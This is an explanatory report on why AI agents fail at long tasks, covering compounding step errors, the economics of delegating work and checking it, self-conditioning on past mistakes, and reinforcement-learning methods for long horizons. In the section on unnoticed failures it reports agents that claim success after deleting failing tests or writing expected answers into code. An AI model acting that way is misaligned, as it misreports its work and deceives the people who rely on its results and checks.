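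In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that the hazard rate probably isn't constant. However, Zhao shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that horizon curves alone can't establish whether the rate rises or falls within a task. On Ord's revised view, agents do better than his first model predicted on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. If so, an agent with a 12-hour half-life probably has a 99% horizon of less than ten minutes. The exact figure depends on the curve used, and Ord calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain".

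### When delegation pays

These numbers look discouraging for anyone who needs 99% reliability, but much useful delegation doesn't. Someone who can recognize a bad result can discard it and do the work by hand. Suppose doing a task by hand costs *V*, running the agent costs *c* and checking its result costs *k*. The person pays *c* and *k* every time and pays *V* as well whenever the agent fails, so the expected cost of delegating is

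*c* + *k* + (1 − *P*)*V*

This is less than *V* when

*P* > (*c* + *k*)/*V*

A 100-step task might cost $400 of an engineer's time, or $20 for an agent to run and $80 to check. Delegating it saves money on average once the agent succeeds more than 25% of the time.

| Step error rate | Probability of success | Expected cost of delegating | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | $481 | −$81 |
| 2% | 13% | $447 | −$47 |
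| 1% | 37% | $354 | $46 |
| 0.5% | 61% | $258 | $142 |
| 0.1% | 90% | $138 | $262 |

The break-even point is an error rate of about 1.4%. An engineer who compares costs would give the agent none of these tasks at an error rate of 1.5% and all of them at 1.3%, although the average cost has fallen by only $20. A smooth improvement in the model can therefore abruptly change how people use it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) proves a more general version of this result. In its model, the worker's expected benefit changes linearly with the share of tasks delegated, so the best share is almost always zero or one, and a tiny change in ability can switch it from one to the other.

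This could be part of why Karpathy noticed such a sudden change. It explains less about a whole company, where tasks have different thresholds and the agent crosses them at different times.

Splitting a job into shorter pieces may not make delegation worthwhile for an agent with a 3% error rate per step. Suppose each step saves $4 of manual work, and every delegation costs $100 to run and check regardless of length. The expected saving in manual work peaks at $48, for tasks of about 33 steps, so delegation loses money at any length. At a 1% error rate, the best length is about 100 steps, which gives the net saving of $46 in the table. At 0.5%, the best length is about 200 steps, and the net saving rises to $194. Shorter pieces can still save money if they also cost less to run and check. An agent with a 3% error rate completes a ten-step piece 74% of the time, for an expected net saving of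 about $20 if running and checking it costs $10.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, provides a real case close to the example. Professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks from their own work and compared the models' results with a human expert's without knowing which was which. On the 220 tasks in the public set, the human work cost $361 on average and reviewing a model's result cost $86. The paper's calculation follows the same rule as the example, in which a person tries the model once, reviews the result and does the task by hand if it isn't good enough. Under that rule, delegating saves money when the model's success rate is above a threshold of about 24%.

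GPT-4o beat the human expert on 12.5% of tasks, so using it would have raised the average cost by about 11%. OpenAI's later o4-mini won 29.1% and would have lowered the cost by about 5%. GPT-5 won 39.0% and would have lowered it by about 15%. A result counted as a success only if graders preferred it to the expert's, which is a strict standard. When other experts graded GPT-5's losing results, they most often judged them acceptable but weaker. A manager willing to accept such work would have started saving money sooner.

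Running GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than using the expert, but only 1.18 times cheaper once review and repair were included. Cheaper computation would barely change that second figure, while halving the cost of review would reduce the threshold to about 12%, low enough for GPT-4o to break even.

Retrying after a failure doesn't change the threshold. If each attempt has the same chance of success, someone who keeps trying pays (*c* + *k*)/*P* on average, which is less than *V* under the same condition as for a single attempt. Retrying increases the expected gain when delegation is worthwhile and the expected loss when it isn't. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that with repeated attempts GPT-5 would have been 1.63 times cheaper than the expert, while GPT-4o would have cost nearly twice as much. The calculation underestimates the cost of delegation where failures repeat, as METR's tests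 of GPT-5 suggest they often do, and overestimates it where the person learns from the first failure and writes better instructions.

*Management as AI superpower*, a post on the blog One Useful Thing, applies similar reasoning to GPT-5.2, which tied with or beat the experts 72% of the time. For a task that takes seven hours by hand and an hour to check, it estimates an average saving of three hours. The rule gives four hours before counting the time spent writing instructions. Delegation is much less attractive for a task that takes one hour by hand and half an hour to check, since the agent has to succeed on more than half of its attempts to save any time.

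The rule also helps explain the workplace results from OpenAI, whose agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. For a three-hour task, delegating at that success rate saves time if instructing the agent and checking its work take less than about 83 minutes, so an agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using.

### Failures that nobody notices

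All of this assumes that the person catches every failure. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, the software trainer Jason Gorman (2026) argues that people who report successful runs of hours or days have often missed some. In what he calls "silent failing", the agent reports success, sometimes after deleting the tests that failed or writing the expected answers into the code, and the errors spread into later tasks that depend on the work. He says that mutation testing, which breaks code on purpose to check whether its tests detect the fault, usually shows a high chance that the code is faulty without its owner knowing.

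To include this in the rule, let *u* be the share of failures that get past the check and *L* the total loss from each of them, including any later repair. The expected cost of delegating becomes

*c* + *k* + (1 − *P*)[(1 − *u*)*V* + *uL*]

Suppose an unnoticed failure costs $4,000, ten times as much as doing the task by hand. At a 1% step error rate, the $46 saving from delegation disappears if the check misses even 2% of failures. The success rate the agent needs to make delegation worthwhile rises quickly as the check misses more failures.

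| Quality of the check | Success needed | Highest step error rate at which delegation pays |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every failure | 25% | 1.4% |
| Misses 10% of failures | 61% | 0.5% |
| Misses half of failures | 86% | 0.15% |
| No check, saving the $80 | 90.5% | 0.1% |

An agent that works unsupervised therefore needs an error rate about fourteen times lower than one whose work a person checks perfectly. This assumes that missing a failure is worse than doing the task by hand. For a throwaway prototype the reverse may be true, and delegation is then worthwhile even with a careless check.

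Gorman's post includes few measurements, but Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested something very close to his claim in *FeatureArc*. They gave ten coding agents 73 software features to build in two to ten stages, each extending the code from the stage before. Hidden tests checked the work, and the agents never saw the results. The agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time but produced a complete, working feature only 28.5% of the time. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, they never noticed the earlier error. Of the 525 runs in which at least one stage failed, only 14 ended with a working feature, so the assumption that agents can't recover from errors was nearly true here.

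A person who relied on the agents' own tests would have been almost no better off than one who didn't check at all. Those tests passed at the end of about three-quarters of stages, but only 52.7% of those stages also passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages.

Rerunning the agent and comparing the results may not expose the failure either. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times on each of 50 software faults. GPT-5 submitted a repair every time, but only 44% of its repairs passed the project's tests. On 19 of the faults, all five of its repairs were wrong, usually in similar ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a repair in only 70% of runs and fixed the fault in 50% of runs. When it submitted nothing, the person knew the fault still needed fixing, so they had to catch a smaller share of its failures by checking.

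The most severe failures may also be the hardest to catch. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways agents depart from what a person wanted, and found that users considered the more severe failures harder to notice. These are perceptions rather than measured detection rates, but if they are right, multiplying the average loss by the average share missed underestimates the cost of missed failures. Suppose half of all failures would cost $1,000 each and the person catches them all, while the other half would cost $7,000 each and the person misses them all. Multiplying the average loss of $4,000 by the 50% missed gives $2,000 per failure, but the true figure is $3,500.

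Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimated savings exclude such losses. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. If reviewers missed all of these, an average loss of roughly $3,000 per failure would cancel the savings.

The person who delegates a task may bear only part of the cost of a failure. If the engineer using the agent with a 1% error rate personally bears only $500 of the $4,000 loss from a missed failure, skipping the check costs the engineer $337 on average, less than the $354 cost of checking perfectly and repairing every failure. But the employer's expected cost is more than $2,500 for a task that costs $400 by hand. Huang and colleagues show that this can happen even when the worker reasons correctly, and that a better AI can make it worse by leading people to stop checking.

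Gorman concludes that nobody has shown reliable long-run autonomy and that this kind of technology probably never will achieve it. FeatureArc supports the first claim for unattended software work. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 49.3% of the features, and across all ten agents only 1.5% of runs succeeded on features with five or more stages. The prediction about the technology doesn't follow, because unsupervised delegation also becomes worthwhile once the error rate is low enough. Until then, a company can run its own tests between stages and tell the agent about failures, which the agent had to find for itself in FeatureArc.

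## Why the error rate changes during a task

The compounding formula uses the same error rate for step 500 as for step 5. Testing that assumption requires a task whose steps are about equally hard, since otherwise the error rate could rise just because the later steps are harder. Sinha and colleagues built such a task, which involves little more than keeping a running sum.

### A running sum

The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to the total so far and reports the new total. The dictionary contains all the knowledge the task requires and the given words determine the steps, so any failure is in carrying out the instructions. The experiment compared seven open models, four from the Qwen3 family (4, 8, 14 and 32 billion weights) and three from the Gemma3 family (4, 12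 and 27 billion). All had to answer without thinking tokens.

All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, which lasted longest, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result. A model that got 99% of turns right would have taken 69 turns to fail that often.

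The first turn is somewhat easier than later ones because the total starts at zero, so the models only have to look up a number. They were much more accurate at looking up or adding alone than at doing both. But accuracy on individual turns kept falling long after the first, so the assumption of a constant error rate fails even on this very uniform task.

Larger models lasted much longer, even though the extra knowledge they can store doesn't help with this task. One possible reason is that a large network computes the same thing in several redundant ways, so an error in one has less effect on the result. When the researchers imitated this by taking a majority vote over many answers from a smaller model, accuracy rose only a little. They tested too few sizes in each model family to fit a scaling law, but the benefit of size did not seem to shrink. This is unusually clean evidence for the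 scaling explanation, because size improved reliability on a task that the models could already do.

### How mistakes lead to more mistakes

As a run continues, the context gets longer and fills up with the model's own answers, some of them wrong. To separate these two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so they did not count an old mistake twice.

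Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when every earlier answer in the history was correct, a drop due to length alone. The drop was smaller in larger models, and three with more than 200 billion weights (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect. When the history contained wrong answers, even these three did worse, and accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones. Larger size did not reduce it. The researchers suggest that pretraining is responsible, because it teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of arithmetic errors is most likely to continue with more of them.

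Thinking made a large difference. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Their developers had used RL to train them to reason before answering.

RL may explain why the model stops conditioning on its mistakes, since rewarding correct answers should make it less likely to imitate its earlier turns. But the setup also deletes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn more or less afresh. Another experiment suggests that this matters, because Gemma3-12B lasted longer when it saw only its most recent turns, with no thinking and no change to its weights. That works for a running sum because the latest total contains everything the model needs to continue, but an agent repairing a login system needs to remember what it did in the first hour. Thinking tokens alone were not enough,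 since models that merely followed an instruction to reason step by step still conditioned on their mistakes. The experiments don't establish how much of the improvement came from RL and how much from the deleted text.

Asking models to check their previous total before each turn helped less. The Gemma3 models improved at first, then used up their context windows and collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing, and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself.

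Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B's score fell below 50% so early. The score counts a run as failed from its first mistake, and until then all of the model's previous answers are correct. Self-conditioning matters in tasks that can still succeed after a mistake, which include most of the work people give to agents.

### Two thousand additions in one turn

The researchers also gave models all the words at once and looked for the longest list each model could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, no model managed more than six words, not even DeepSeek-V3, which has 670 billion weights. DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version, managed more than 100. The table compares the results of four other thinking models with their METR horizons, as tdo and others reported in a forum thread.

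| Model | Longest sum in one turn, 80% success | METR's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 steps | 137 minutes |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 steps | 68 minutes |
| Grok 4 | 384 steps | 110 minutes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 steps | 39 minutes |

If its error rate is constant, GPT-5's score corresponds to about one unrepaired error in 10,000 additions. The best of the four models is 18 times better than the worst at addition but only 3.5 times better on METR's software tasks, where Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet also rank in the opposite order. Reliability at mechanical steps therefore seems to account for only part of what METR measures. All four models are from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones.

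A transformer could in principle add a list of numbers in parallel, so a future model might learn a shortcut. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of two-by-two matrices, which models probably have to multiply in order. Models failed to multiply even two matrices without thinking, but got much further with it. There is also some evidence that a change of architecture helps. Qwen3-Next, which combines standard attention with another mechanism designed for long contexts, beat larger models that use standard attention alone.

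### Adding recovery to the formula

To add recovery, let *e* count every mistake, repaired or not, and let *r* be the share of mistakes the agent repairs in time. Only *e*(1 − *r*) of the steps then do lasting damage, and a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability

*P* = (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))^*n*

| Step error rate | Mistakes repaired | Unrepaired error rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 1% | 69 steps |
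| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 138 steps |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 693 steps |
| 1% | 99% | 0.01% | 6,931 steps |
| 0.1% | none | 0.1% | 693 steps |

Two agents with a horizon of 693 steps can therefore work very differently. One may make a mistake about once in a thousand steps and never fix it, while the other makes about seven mistakes in a task of that length and fixes them all half of the time. Their pass rates are identical, so telling them apart requires reading the transcripts.

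"Step error" can therefore mean either the rate at which an agent makes mistakes, which the running sum measures, or the rate at which it leaves them unrepaired, which determines the horizon. The hundredfold fall that METR's horizons imply between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 is in unrepaired errors. Agents could have achieved it by making a tenth as many mistakes and cutting the share left unrepaired to a tenth. Small improvements in recovery compound just as small improvements in accuracy do, so repairing 95% of mistakes instead of 90% doubles the horizon.

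Repairs add steps, but this hardly changes the result. If each repair takes ten extra steps, seven repairs lengthen a 693-step task by about a tenth. The share of mistakes repaired matters far more, and it depends on whether anything exposes them. Chen and colleagues' survey of research on long-running agents lists among its important negative findings that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves without an outside check. The coding agents in FeatureArc had no such check and almost never noticed their earlier errors. At a 1% error rate, an agent that repairs only 5% of its mistakes has a horizon of 73 steps, barely longer than with no recovery at all.

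Self-conditioning can undo much of the benefit of recovery, because a repaired mistake usually stays in the context. Suppose the agent that repairs 90% of its mistakes errs on 1% of steps while its context contains no mistakes and on 5% once it contains one. Its 50% horizon falls from 693 steps to about 225. The fivefold increase is only an illustration, but this effect is why a harness that removes failed attempts from the context might lengthen an agent's horizon without improving the model.

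### Runs that fall apart

If an agent's confused history also makes recovery less likely, long runs will tend to go either well or very badly. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of recovering at each step kept the agent on track about 91% of the time. If that chance drops to 0.1% and the chance of going off track stays the same, the agent is on track only 9% of the time in the long run, and each derailment lasts a thousand steps on average.

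In Vending-Bench, a test that Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson introduced in February 2025, an agent manages a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each decision is easy, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens. In early tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it broke down. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went into loops from which they rarely recovered. The breakdowns had no clear connection with when the context window filled up, so running out of room doesn't seem to have caused them. Differences in difficulty between tasks can't be the cause either, because the same model succeeded in one run and broke down in another on the same task.

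Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that something similar had happened in about 48% of failures on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, 33% on the simulated shop WebShop and 20% on GAIA, a test for general assistants. One shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results until it could no longer succeed. These percentages are rough because the researchers read the annotations and decided which ones fitted, and they point out that whether a step was correct on such tasks is often a matter of opinion. An agent can also repeat itself because it fails to generate a better approach, which would look the same in the annotations.

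### Is the hazard rate constant?

METR's data allow a different test of whether the hazard rate is constant. If it is, every model's 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon, whatever the model's ability.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 80 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.25 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
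| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | about 70 minutes | 0.10 |

All four ratios are lower than constant hazard predicts, and the strongest model has the lowest ratio, but no single row is decisive. For example, tdo's thread gives a confidence interval of 8 to 65 minutes for GPT-5's 80% horizon, which includes the 44 minutes that constant hazard predicts.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that some of the shortfall comes from how METR fits its curves. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. These failures flatten the whole fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours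 to 9 even though the changed results were strictly better.

The apparent decline in the ratio may also be noise. METR tested about ten ways of fitting the data on families of tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope, and therefore the same ratio, for every model gave the best predictions. Nguyen and Fithian found that a shared slope did better than separate ones on eleven of their twelve measures. For Opus 4.6, the shared slope gives a ratio of about 0.19, almost the same as GPT-5's own.

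Errors in the human times also lower the ratio. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of experts' estimates within a factor of four. Correcting for this noise gives ratios for Opus 4.6 between 0.17 and 0.23 across four kinds of curve, each fitted with and without the publicly available tasks. These are closer to 0.32 but still well below it. The correction is very uncertain, and if both horizons were wrong by the largest amounts METR considers plausible, the ratio would rise to about 0.36. A constant hazard rate is therefore unlikely, though the data don't quite exclude it.

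### Safer late minutes or easier tasks

One way to get a low ratio is for the hazard rate to fall as a task proceeds. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for survival times in medicine and engineering. It adds one number, *k*, to Ord's half-life formula:

*P* = (1/2)^((*t*/*h*)^*k*)

The hazard rate is constant when *k* is 1 and falls over time when *k* is below 1. At 0.6, it drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for the people METR had timed. These estimates persuaded Ord to stop assuming a constant rate.

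| *k* | Ratio of 80% to 50% horizon | Success on tasks four times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 0.32 | 6% |
| 0.6 (typical agent, according to Ord) | 0.15 | 20% |
| 0.37 (people) | 0.05 | 31% |

More capable models had a much lower hazard throughout a task, but their *k* was no closer to the human value. Hamilton suggests that larger models make fewer errors but get no better at lowering their hazard during a task the way people do, and warns against drawing strong conclusions from so little data. The Weibull curve also fits no better overall than METR's logistic curve, with each fitting better for seven of the 14 models. At the extremes, the Weibull curve is implausible. It implies that a person with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a *k* of 0.37 would have a 99% horizon of about half a second.

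METR's data don't show when a failed run went wrong. The curve's estimate for the second hour of a task therefore comes from comparing one-hour tasks with two-hour tasks, which are different tasks. If some kinds of work are much harder for an agent than others, the hazard rate will appear to change during a task even when it is constant within each one.

Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 35 minutes, and the other half are easier, with a half-life of 22 hours. As task length increases, failures on the hard tasks soon pull average success below 80%. Once the agent is failing nearly all the hard tasks, the average falls slowly. This agent has an 80% horizon of 25 minutes and a 50% horizon of 135 minutes, almost exactly GPT-5's figures. If it makes six attempts at each task that is a little over two hours long, it succeeds every time on about 32% of them, fails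 every time on 33%, and has mixed results on the rest. METR reports that GPT-5's results on tasks of about that length fall into the same three groups, with roughly a third of tasks in each.

A falling hazard rate alone can't explain why GPT-5's repeated runs so often have the same outcome, though the match doesn't prove that tasks fall into two distinct groups.

Analysts disagree about how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on randomly chosen tasks, because very hard tasks lower the average success rate. METR's own estimate was about 15 minutes. METR's staff replied to the post that their curve already reflects the hard tasks because it is fitted to every task of each length. A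 statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, which gave recent AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the post's model treats errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

Large differences between tasks matter for the scaling explanation because they change what a longer horizon means. Part of the rise in horizons probably came from agents learning to do things they had always failed at, but in an average step error rate this appears as a small improvement everywhere.

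## How reinforcement learning improves long chains of actions

An agent can complete longer tasks when it makes fewer mistakes or corrects more of them. Reinforcement learning can help with both, because the model attempts whole tasks and its own mistakes become part of the training data.

### One training round

The login repair can serve as a training task. The training software sets up 16 identical copies of the broken project and has the model attempt the repair in each. These rollouts differ because the software picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. When all the rollouts have ended, the software runs the project's tests on each copy and gives that rollout a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

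The software then compares each rollout with its group. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, a rollout with reward *rᵢ* has the advantage

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

The mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's 16 rewards. If four rollouts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failing rollout gets −0.58.

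Finally, an algorithm adjusts the weights. It makes every token the model wrote in a passing rollout slightly more likely in the same context, and every token it wrote in a failing one slightly less likely, in proportion to the advantage. It doesn't train the model to predict text that came from the environment, such as error messages. Most versions also limit how far one update can move a token's probability. The updated model then makes the next set of attempts.

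A real round covers many tasks at once. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 90 rounds, each with 90 tasks and 32 rollouts per task, or 2,880 rollouts per round.

### How a model learns to recover

The main alternative to RL is imitation, in which developers train the model to reproduce good transcripts token by token. An expert's transcript of the login repair contains few mistakes, so the model learns what to do in the situations experts encounter. Once the agent has misread the fault, it is in a situation the transcripts don't cover. In RL, the training data include the model's own misreadings and what it did next.

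A single reward at the end of a rollout can teach a model to recover from mistakes, at least on average. Suppose the model misreads the fault in half of its rollouts. When it reads the fault correctly, 60% of its repairs pass. After a misreading, it goes back to the file half the time and then passes 40% of the time, but it never passes if it carries on. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average reward is 0.4. Rollouts with a correct reading average 0.2 above that, those in which the model carried on after a misreading average 0.4 below it, and those in which it went back match it. Training therefore makes misreadings rarer and makes the model go back more often after one.

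In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) compared RL with imitation on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate nine simulated apps, including ones for payments, email and shopping. They trained a model with 32 billion weights on 72 tasks, with six rollouts per task and up to 40 interactions per rollout. The reward was the share of a task's tests that passed. Their method, LOOP, compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other rollouts for the same task but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide the difference by the standard deviation.

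| Training | Standard tasks solved | Harder tasks solved, with some new apps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 21.0% |
| Imitating reference solutions | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Imitating its own successes, one round | 47.9% | 26.4% |
| Imitating its own successes, many rounds | 58.3% | 32.8% |
| GRPO | 58.0% | 39.5% |
| LOOP | 71.3% | 45.7% |

The collapse in the second row is weak evidence against imitation in general. The researchers made those transcripts from finished programs, so the transcripts probably show little of the looking up and checking an agent needs to do. Training the model repeatedly to imitate its own successes is a more telling comparison, and it matched GRPO on the standard tasks. Much of the benefit seems to come from training the model on its own attempts, whichever algorithm makes the updates.

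RL training with LOOP made the agent err less often and give up less often after an error, and these two rates determine how often errors go unrepaired. Execution errors fell from 0.23 to 0.08 per turn, and the agent gave up after a failed call to an app about a third as often. It also read the apps' documentation more and nearly stopped writing that it was "assuming" something.

### When every rollout fails

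If all 16 rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all 16 pass. When rollouts succeed independently with probability *p*, the share of groups of size *n* that carry no signal is

*p*^*n* + (1 − *p*)^*n*

For the 100-step task used earlier, with a constant step error rate and no recovery, this gives:

| Step error rate of the starting model | Success on the task | Groups of 16 with no signal |
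|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 91% |
| 3% | 4.8% | 46% |
| 2% | 13% | 10% |
| 1% | 37% | less than 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 20% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 85% |

RL on long tasks helps only once the starting model is good enough. At a 5% error rate, nine groups in ten provide no training signal, while at 1% almost every group is useful. At low success rates, the useful groups are also noisy. If one rollout in 16 passes, its advantage is 3.9 and each failure's is −0.26, so the update depends heavily on a single attempt that may have passed by luck. A better pretrained model starts with a higher score and also learns more from each round of RL, which makes it hard to separate the contributions of pretraining and RL.

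The bottom rows show the opposite problem. As a model masters its training tasks, they stop providing a signal to learn from, so developers have to supply harder ones.

In practice, the share of groups that provide no training signal is probably higher than in the table, because success rates vary across tasks. If a model always fails half of the tasks and succeeds on 10% of its attempts at the rest, its average success rate is still 5%, but 59% of groups provide no signal.

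In AI Engineer's *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026), Ross Taylor, who led reasoning research at Meta, recalls an early attempt that fits this account. His team applied RL with checkable rewards to Llama 2, a model from 2023. Its scores improved, but it didn't learn to reflect and backtrack as later reasoning models do. Taylor now blames the weaker base model, less RL compute and a context window of about 4,000 tokens, though no experiment separated those causes.

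Larger groups help, but the number of rollouts needed rises steeply with task length. At a 3% error rate per step, a developer who wants some signal from 80% of groups needs about 33 rollouts per group for a 100-step task and about 710 for a 200-step task.

### Working up to long tasks

An approach that takes fewer resources is to start with tasks short enough for the model to complete sometimes. In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) built long tasks by chaining school mathematics problems, so that the answer to one supplies a number in the next. They trained a model with 3 billion weights first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, rewarding only the final answer. The other training schedules in the table used the same amount of compute.

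| Training | 1 problem | Chain of 2 | Chain of 3 | Chain of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% |
| Random mix of lengths | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Lengthening from one to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% |

The lengthening schedule improved accuracy on chains far more than any other schedule did. Training only on chains of five made the model worse at chains of five, as one would expect if too few rollouts earned a reward. Motwani and colleagues show in a simplified mathematical model that the number of rollouts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with chain length when training starts at full length, but only in proportion to length under their schedule.

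The second row fits poorly with the simplest version of the scaling explanation. Training on single problems reduced the error rate per problem from 17% to 13% but barely changed the results on chains. Before training, the model solved 83% of single problems, so it should have solved 69% of pairs if errors were independent, but it solved only 35%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long chains require skills that single problems don't, such as keeping track of intermediate results. The chained versions may also be harder to read, since a reference to an earlier answer replaces an ordinary number. In either case, the model got much better at chains only after RL included them.

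The gains carried over to some other tasks. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after training on single problems. Accuracy doubled on a set of logic puzzles but fell slightly on geometry.

In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) kept the tasks the same and lengthened the rollouts. On a search task, agents allowed ten turns from the start improved quickly and then collapsed, while agents limited to five turns learned steadily but stopped improving. Raising the limit in stages worked better than either. Across five benchmarks, ordinary RL raised the scores of a model with 7 billion weights by 12 to 49 points, and the staged schedule added another 2 to 6.5 points.

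In one of their examples, the agents were asked to subscribe to a popular post in a forum. The trained agent recovered from a "Page not found" error by going back, looking through the list of forums and then finding the right one by searching. The untrained agent clicked on the same plain text until it had used up its 15 actions.

### Many attempts at hard tasks

Pu and colleagues kept AppWorld's hard tasks in training and ran more attempts at each one. They argue that RL on final outcomes has looked weak because earlier researchers used too few attempts per group. LOOP, for example, left the hardest AppWorld tasks out of training and used groups of six attempts. With a pass-or-fail reward and a 5% chance of success, all six attempts would fail in about 74% of groups, leaving no training signal. Giving partial credit for passing some of the tests, as LOOP did, makes up for this, but it can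 also reward progress in the wrong direction.

Their method, CANOPY, uses groups of 32 rollouts, rewards only complete success, and penalizes the model for drifting far from its starting version. It raised the score of a model with 14 billion weights from 22.8% to 79.5% on AppWorld's standard tasks. Groups in which every rollout failed disappeared within about ten rounds, and the hardest tasks kept providing a training signal after the model had mastered the others.

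The researchers then retrained the model with one change at a time. Reducing the group size to eight lowered the score by 16.4 points, and leaving out the hardest tasks lowered it by 6. Giving partial credit lowered it by 1.8 points, which is close to noise. These results support the claim that outcome rewards can suffice, but each variant was trained only once. The runs with groups of eight also used only a quarter as many rollouts, and Pu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of larger groups from that of more rollouts.

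Some researchers argue that RL only makes a model do more reliably what it could already do occasionally. In CANOPY, the untrained model solved 58.9% of the standard tasks at least once in four attempts, while the trained model solved 86.9% in a single attempt. However, four attempts are too few to show everything the untrained model can solve. Motwani and colleagues allowed up to 128 attempts, and on chains of six to eight problems the model they trained still did much better than the untrained one, while ordinary RL gave no lasting advantage.

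Training on the same principles raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score from 31.3% to 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, although none of the training tasks came from the projects in the test. Making the AppWorld server more reliable also helped. Before the team did so, similar runs had stalled at about 47% because server crashes looked like agent failures.

### Credit for individual actions

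Even a group with both successes and failures reveals little about any single action. In CANOPY's training, each reward covered an average of 42.5 turns and nearly 11,000 tokens. *BranPO* points out that an agent may correct an early mistake or ruin a promising start, so the outcome can be a misleading guide to individual steps.

This credit assignment problem is worse in longer tasks. Suppose that at one step an agent chooses between a harmless action and one that ruins the task 10% of the time, and that it has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each of the other steps. In a ten-step task, the riskier action lowers the success rate from 91% to 82%, and detecting the difference at two standard errors takes about 110 rollouts with each action. In a 100-step task, the success rate falls from 37% to 33%, and detecting the difference takes about 1,300 rollouts with each action. RL can work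 with less certainty about each action because small adjustments accumulate over many rounds, but those adjustments get noisier as tasks get longer.

Some methods compare different actions taken from the same situation across several rollouts. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* found that this comparison can be unreliable when there are few rollouts, because a rare action that happened to precede a success gets too much credit.

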